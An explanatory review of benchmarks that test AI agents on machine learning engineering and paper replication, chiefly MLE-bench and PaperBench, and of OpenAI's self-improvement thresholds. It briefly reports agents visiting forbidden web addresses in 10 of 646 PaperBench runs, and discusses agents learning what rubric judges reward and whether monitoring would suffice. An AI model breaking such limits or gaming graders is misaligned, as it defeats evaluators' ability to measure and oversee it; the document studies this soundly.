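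The Claude Code result suggests that specialised scaffolds matter less when the model is strong. General-purpose scaffolds won almost no medals in 2024. Two years later Claude Code, also a general-purpose scaffold, won medals in 73.3% of the contests, though it ran on better hardware.

Weaker models still depend heavily on their scaffolds. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, ran Qwen3-14B, a small model, on the 22 Low contests. It won medals in 27.3% of them with AIDE and 9.1% with another scaffold, AIRA. After they trained it on hundreds of artificial tasks with tiny datasets, its scores rose to 31.8% with AIDE and 22.7% with AIRA. A larger Qwen model given the same training stayed at 13.6% with AIDE. In *MLExpert* (2026), the small model Nex-N2.5-mini won medals in 47.0% of the Low contests with a scaffold made for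 this work and 36.4% with Claude Code.

An agent can also improve by keeping what it learns. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes a system that scored 40.9% on the Low contests in a single pass from a cold start, and 77.3% after it had accumulated reusable skills over several phases.

### The full benchmark and the Lite version

These last three papers use only the Low contests. Chan and colleagues recommend this subset, called MLE-bench Lite, to save compute, since one pass through the full benchmark takes 1,800 hours of GPU time. But a Lite score is a poor predictor of the full score because Lite leaves out all the harder contests. ScienceFlow, for example, scored 80.3% on Low, 74.6% on Medium and 44.4% on High.

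Lite scores also no longer separate the best agents. Six entries in Huawei's table have the same Lite score, 80.3%, while their full scores range from 61.3% to 70.2%. Because Lite has only 22 contests, one extra medal in a single run raises that run's score by 4.5 points, so Qwen3-14B's drop from 27.3% to 9.1% was a difference of four contests.

### Medical imaging

If agents have learned machine learning engineering in general, they should also do well in contests outside MLE-bench. Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2026), in *ReX-MLE*, tested this with 20 tasks from medical imaging competitions, such as outlining the damage from a stroke in a brain scan. They ran three scaffolds that have entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard (AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent), mainly with GPT-5, for 24 hours per task.

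The agents did badly. Of the 60 results, 35 were either in the 0th percentile or failures. On average, AIDE placed in the 9th percentile, ML-Master in the 5th and R&D-Agent in the 12th. On the stroke task, scored from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect outline), the best agent scored 0.04 and the human standard was 0.79.

Kenia and colleagues compared the agents with only the top ten human entries in each competition, so the percentiles sound worse than they are. An agent in the 0th percentile did worse than all ten, but not necessarily worse than everyone who entered. The raw scores are clearer evidence of poor performance, since an outline that overlaps the damage by 0.04 is useless.

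Kenia and colleagues also ran the agents on 11 medical contests from MLE-bench itself, with and without the first-place team's report on its method. The report didn't reliably help. AIDE, for example, improved in four of the ten contests that had a report and got worse in five. Knowing a winning strategy was therefore not enough for these agents to carry it out, which is relevant to the worry about contamination.

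Newer agents may be much better at this. One MLE-bench contest involves outlining the stomach and intestines in scans. The best of the three agents scored 0.58 on it without the winner's report, compared with a human standard of 0.88. In August 2026, Praxist scored 0.87.

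## PaperBench: can AI agents replicate research, and what would that show?

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), Sherburn's other benchmark for OpenAI, tests whether an agent can replicate a research paper's results, starting from the paper. In an MLE-bench contest, the agent is given a problem, a dataset and a score to improve. A paper is harder to work from because it usually omits details needed to repeat the experiments.

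Replication here means getting a paper's results with code the agent has written from scratch. Rerunning the paper's original code is a smaller job that mostly involves installing the right software and fixing what breaks. An older benchmark, CORE-Bench, covers that. Original research is a bigger job because researchers have to choose a question and design experiments without knowing whether the idea will work, while a replicator knows it has worked at least once.

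### Twenty papers and a clean rerun

The 20 papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), whose organisers selected them for talks or spotlight presentations. They cover 12 topics, including language models, probabilistic methods and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need at least several days to replicate one paper.

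An agent receives the paper and a note from its authors that clears up ambiguities and rules some parts out of scope. It may browse the web but not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, found violations in 10 of 646 runs, and gave those runs a score of zero. Each agent in the main experiment had up to 12 hours, one GPU and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models.

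The agent hands in its code with a script that runs all the experiments. Starace and colleagues then run the script on a clean machine to tell freshly computed results from numbers the agent had already put in a file. They allowed 12 hours for this, but the agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that the agents attempted little of the papers' experimental work.

### Grading with a rubric

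Each paper has a rubric, which Starace and colleagues wrote over several weeks with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a weighted tree of pass-or-fail requirements, and the agent never sees it. Together, the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 individually graded requirements.

Some requirements are about the code, some about whether it ran, and some about the results. For example, one of the papers is about predicting which examples a language model will forget when it is trained further. Its rubric checks whether the agent wrote code to generate a model's predictions on a certain dataset, whether the agent's script ran and recorded the accuracy of a simplified version of the method, and whether that version did worse, as it did in the paper.

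The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a rubric has a branch for the main method, with weight 3, and a branch for a side experiment, with weight 1. The agent meets three of four equally important requirements in the main branch (75%) and none in the other (0%). Its replication score is

$$\frac{3 \times 75\% + 1 \times 0\%}{3 + 1} = 56.25\%,$$

or about 56%. This doesn't mean that the agent replicated 56% of the paper's results. It might have written good code and never run it, in which case it replicated none of them.

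### The automated judge

Human experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, for most of the grading. For each requirement, the model reads the paper, the rubric and the ten files it ranks as most relevant. Grading an attempt this way costs about $66.

To check the judge, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the results. They report an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's passes that the human graders also passed, with recall, the share of the human graders' passes that the judge also passed:

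$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect judge would score 1, and random grading scored 0.49. o3-mini's overall accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the human graders on about one requirement in six. A more expensive judge, o1, scored only 0.84 and cost $830 per paper.

### The 2025 results

Starace and colleagues ran six models on all 20 papers with a basic scaffold. Most of the models often stopped early, with a message that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers therefore reran three of them with a scaffold that removed the option to stop and told the model to work in small steps.

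| Model | Basic scaffold | Scaffold without early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | not tested |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Changing the scaffold reversed the order of the top two models. Claude had seldom stopped early, so it had less to gain from the change. Starace and colleagues also suspect that the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models.

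PaperBench also tested eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three continued. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours.

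This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it uses the best of three people's scores but o1's average over three runs. The humans also worked on the papers they felt most confident about, and could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. Even so, they fell well short of 100%. The papers' original code would not earn full marks either, since it is often incomplete or buggy.

### The code-only version and the scores in 2026

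A 12-hour attempt by o1 at one paper cost about $400, so Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev. This version skips rerunning the agent's code, and the judge grades only the requirements about what the code contains. o1 scored 43.4% on it. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so one score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other.

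The latest published scores are for the code-only version. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The team used the basic scaffold, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The closest comparison from 2025 is o1's 43.4%, although the scaffold and judge were different. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0% is not comparable because it comes from the full test.

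Starace and colleagues fitted a straight line to o1's results, which puts a code-only score of 93% at about 47% on the full test. That estimate is probably too low for a current model. The agents of 2025 ran very few of the papers' experiments, but according to The Decoder's 2026 article on the launch of Qwen3.8-Max, that model worked alone for about five days on a paper about selecting training data. With no starter code, it wrote 7,600 lines, ran 33 training jobs on GPUs and reproduced all six of the paper's main results.

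Other groups have built on PaperBench. Snorkel AI's *PaperBench* (2026) introduces PaperBench+, a set of harder replication tasks that experts wrote specially for it.

### What OpenAI uses now

OpenAI still listed PaperBench and MLE-bench among its self-improvement tests in the system card for GPT-5.2. By the launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it had introduced a new set of tests that does not include PaperBench, and it used this set again for GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI wanted realistic, end-to-end tasks that newer models can attempt, and some of its older tests had become too easy or contained unsolvable problems.

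OpenAI has revised MLE-bench, which now has 72 problems. It kept the most informative contests and replaced the others with problems from 2025 and 2026, which are less likely to have appeared in models' training data. An agent can now submit up to three times and see its test score. OpenAI ranks the result against solutions it generated with extra computing effort, rather than against human contestants. It warns that the revised version is closer to its ceiling than the original.

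The other tests are closer to the daily work of an AI company:

- In the research debugging test, the model looks for the causes of 41 real faults in OpenAI's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to resolve.
- In KernelGen, it writes and speeds up kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, for OpenAI's own hardware.
- In NanoGPT, it shortens the time needed to train a small language model. The score is the fraction of the original time it saves, and the best human solution saves about 72%.
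- In PostTrainBench Lite, it has five hours and one GPU to improve a small model that has had only its initial training. Full marks mean matching the version that the small model's developers trained to follow instructions.

GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on the debugging test (32 of the 41 faults), below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of its High threshold for self-improvement. No GPT-5.6 model had reached that threshold either, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In November, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it, the first of its released models to do so. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the decision and credits OpenAI for admitting it, but doubts that the added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most.

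### From a score to faster progress

Starace and colleagues share OpenAI's worry that automated research could outpace safety checks. A high benchmark score supports this worry only if the score reflects real ability, the tasks resemble AI research, and the work they involve is what limits how fast that research moves.

### Does the score reflect real ability?

The scores are uncertain partly because the judge makes mistakes. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over thousands of requirements, but a judge that is consistently too generous would inflate every score. The judge can't have been very generous to poor work in 2025, because GPT-4o scored only 4.1% in total. Work that looks good is harder to grade, especially in the code-only version, where a subtle bug may never show up. Starace and colleagues themselves call for testing judges with submissions designed to fool them. With top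 scores between 89% and 93%, small differences in grading could easily change the ranking.

Contamination is a greater concern than it was in 2025. The original code for almost all 20 papers is online, and blocking websites doesn't stop a model from using code it learned in training. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for the models of the time to have learned the code, but expected that this might change. Remembered code would help more in the code-only version, since the original code lacks the script that the full test requires.

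Models may also have practised this kind of task. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, built a large collection of replication tasks for training agents, with rewards determined by automatically generated rubrics. An agent trained on these could become better at replication, and could also learn what a rubric-based judge rewards. New papers and a full rerun would help to separate the two effects. Qwen3.8-Max's five-day replication is useful evidence because the model had to run the experiments, though it is a single case that its developer chose to present.

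A low score can also be misleading, because the scaffold may be at fault. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tested o3-mini on five papers from the code-only version of PaperBench, taking the best of three attempts. The model averaged 17.9% with a basic scaffold and 42.3% with PaperCoder, a scaffold built for turning papers into code. Adding a library of techniques and working code from related papers raised the score to 53.2%. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have badly underestimated the model. In a safety test, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the company might go without safeguards it needs.

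### Do the tasks resemble AI research?

Replication includes much of AI researchers' daily work, such as reading papers, writing code, running experiments and finding out why results look wrong. Falck and colleagues argue that it also involves some of the exploration in open-ended research, because papers leave out details and a replicator has to form and test guesses about them. PaperBench removes some of this difficulty by including clarifications from the papers' authors.

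PaperBench doesn't test whether an agent can choose a research question or judge when to give up on one, because replication requires neither. The method being replicated has already worked, so a failure is probably due to a bug or a missing detail. When a new experiment fails, the idea itself may be wrong, and the researcher has to judge whether it is worth another week of work.

During its five-day run, Qwen3.8-Max replicated the paper, then tried 18 ideas of its own over four rounds. It beat the original method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. This is original research of a kind, but the gain is less than one problem is worth (3.3 points), and the best of 18 attempts could come out ahead partly by luck. Other people had also chosen the question and the measure of success.

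### Does this work limit the pace of research?

Even an agent that wrote perfect code could save only the time researchers spend on coding and debugging. Suppose that is half the time of a project, and agents make this work ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long, so research moves about 1.8 times as fast. If coding and debugging took no time at all, research would only double in speed, because the other half of the work would remain.

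Much of that other half may consist of waiting for experiments to run. PaperBench provides one modest GPU, and OpenAI's NanoGPT test also uses only one. OpenAI acknowledges that the NanoGPT test doesn't show whether a model can design and run training at the scale of the company's largest systems. An agent with many promising ideas still needs enough chips to test them, and large experiments can be necessary because a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one.

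Better engineering can ease this limit, though. A faster kernel gets more calculation out of the same chip, and finding a fault early saves the computing power that a broken experiment would waste. OpenAI gives this as one reason for testing debugging. So a shortage of chips makes some kinds of automated work more valuable, and it weakens the third premise without refuting it.

### Is automated research already speeding up progress?

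OpenAI's High rating of GPT-6.2 Astra is the strongest evidence that AI models can help with AI research. The High threshold depends on how much a model helps the company's own researchers, so the rating is a judgement about research output as well as test scores. OpenAI also had little to gain by overstating the result, since a High rating brings stricter security requirements.

Outside users had already described something similar with the previous Astra model. In Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), testers with early access call the model a fully capable AI engineer, after using it to choose and train models, label data, debug whole systems and direct other agents. They don't measure how much faster their projects went, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Comparing similar projects with and without the model would give better evidence.

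Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect rapid improvement and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change.

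If they are right about the chasm, most tests in this field make agents look closer to automating research than they are. Contest scores, kernel speed and training time are easy to check, and PaperBench turns a fairly open-ended job into thousands of checks. But much AI research can be checked in the same way. A method that trains the same model in half the time is progress, even if the agent that found it can't judge which questions matter. Their point about slow organisations also applies less to AI companies, which build these tools and can adopt them at once.

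Agents could therefore speed up the measurable part of AI research considerably while people continue to choose its direction. OpenAI's debugging test includes a few tasks that fall between these two kinds of work. In six of them, the model has to discover misbehaviour or a faulty training setup in a real experiment without being told what to look for. Results on many more tasks like these would be a better guide to the gap between the two kinds of work than a slightly higher PaperBench score.
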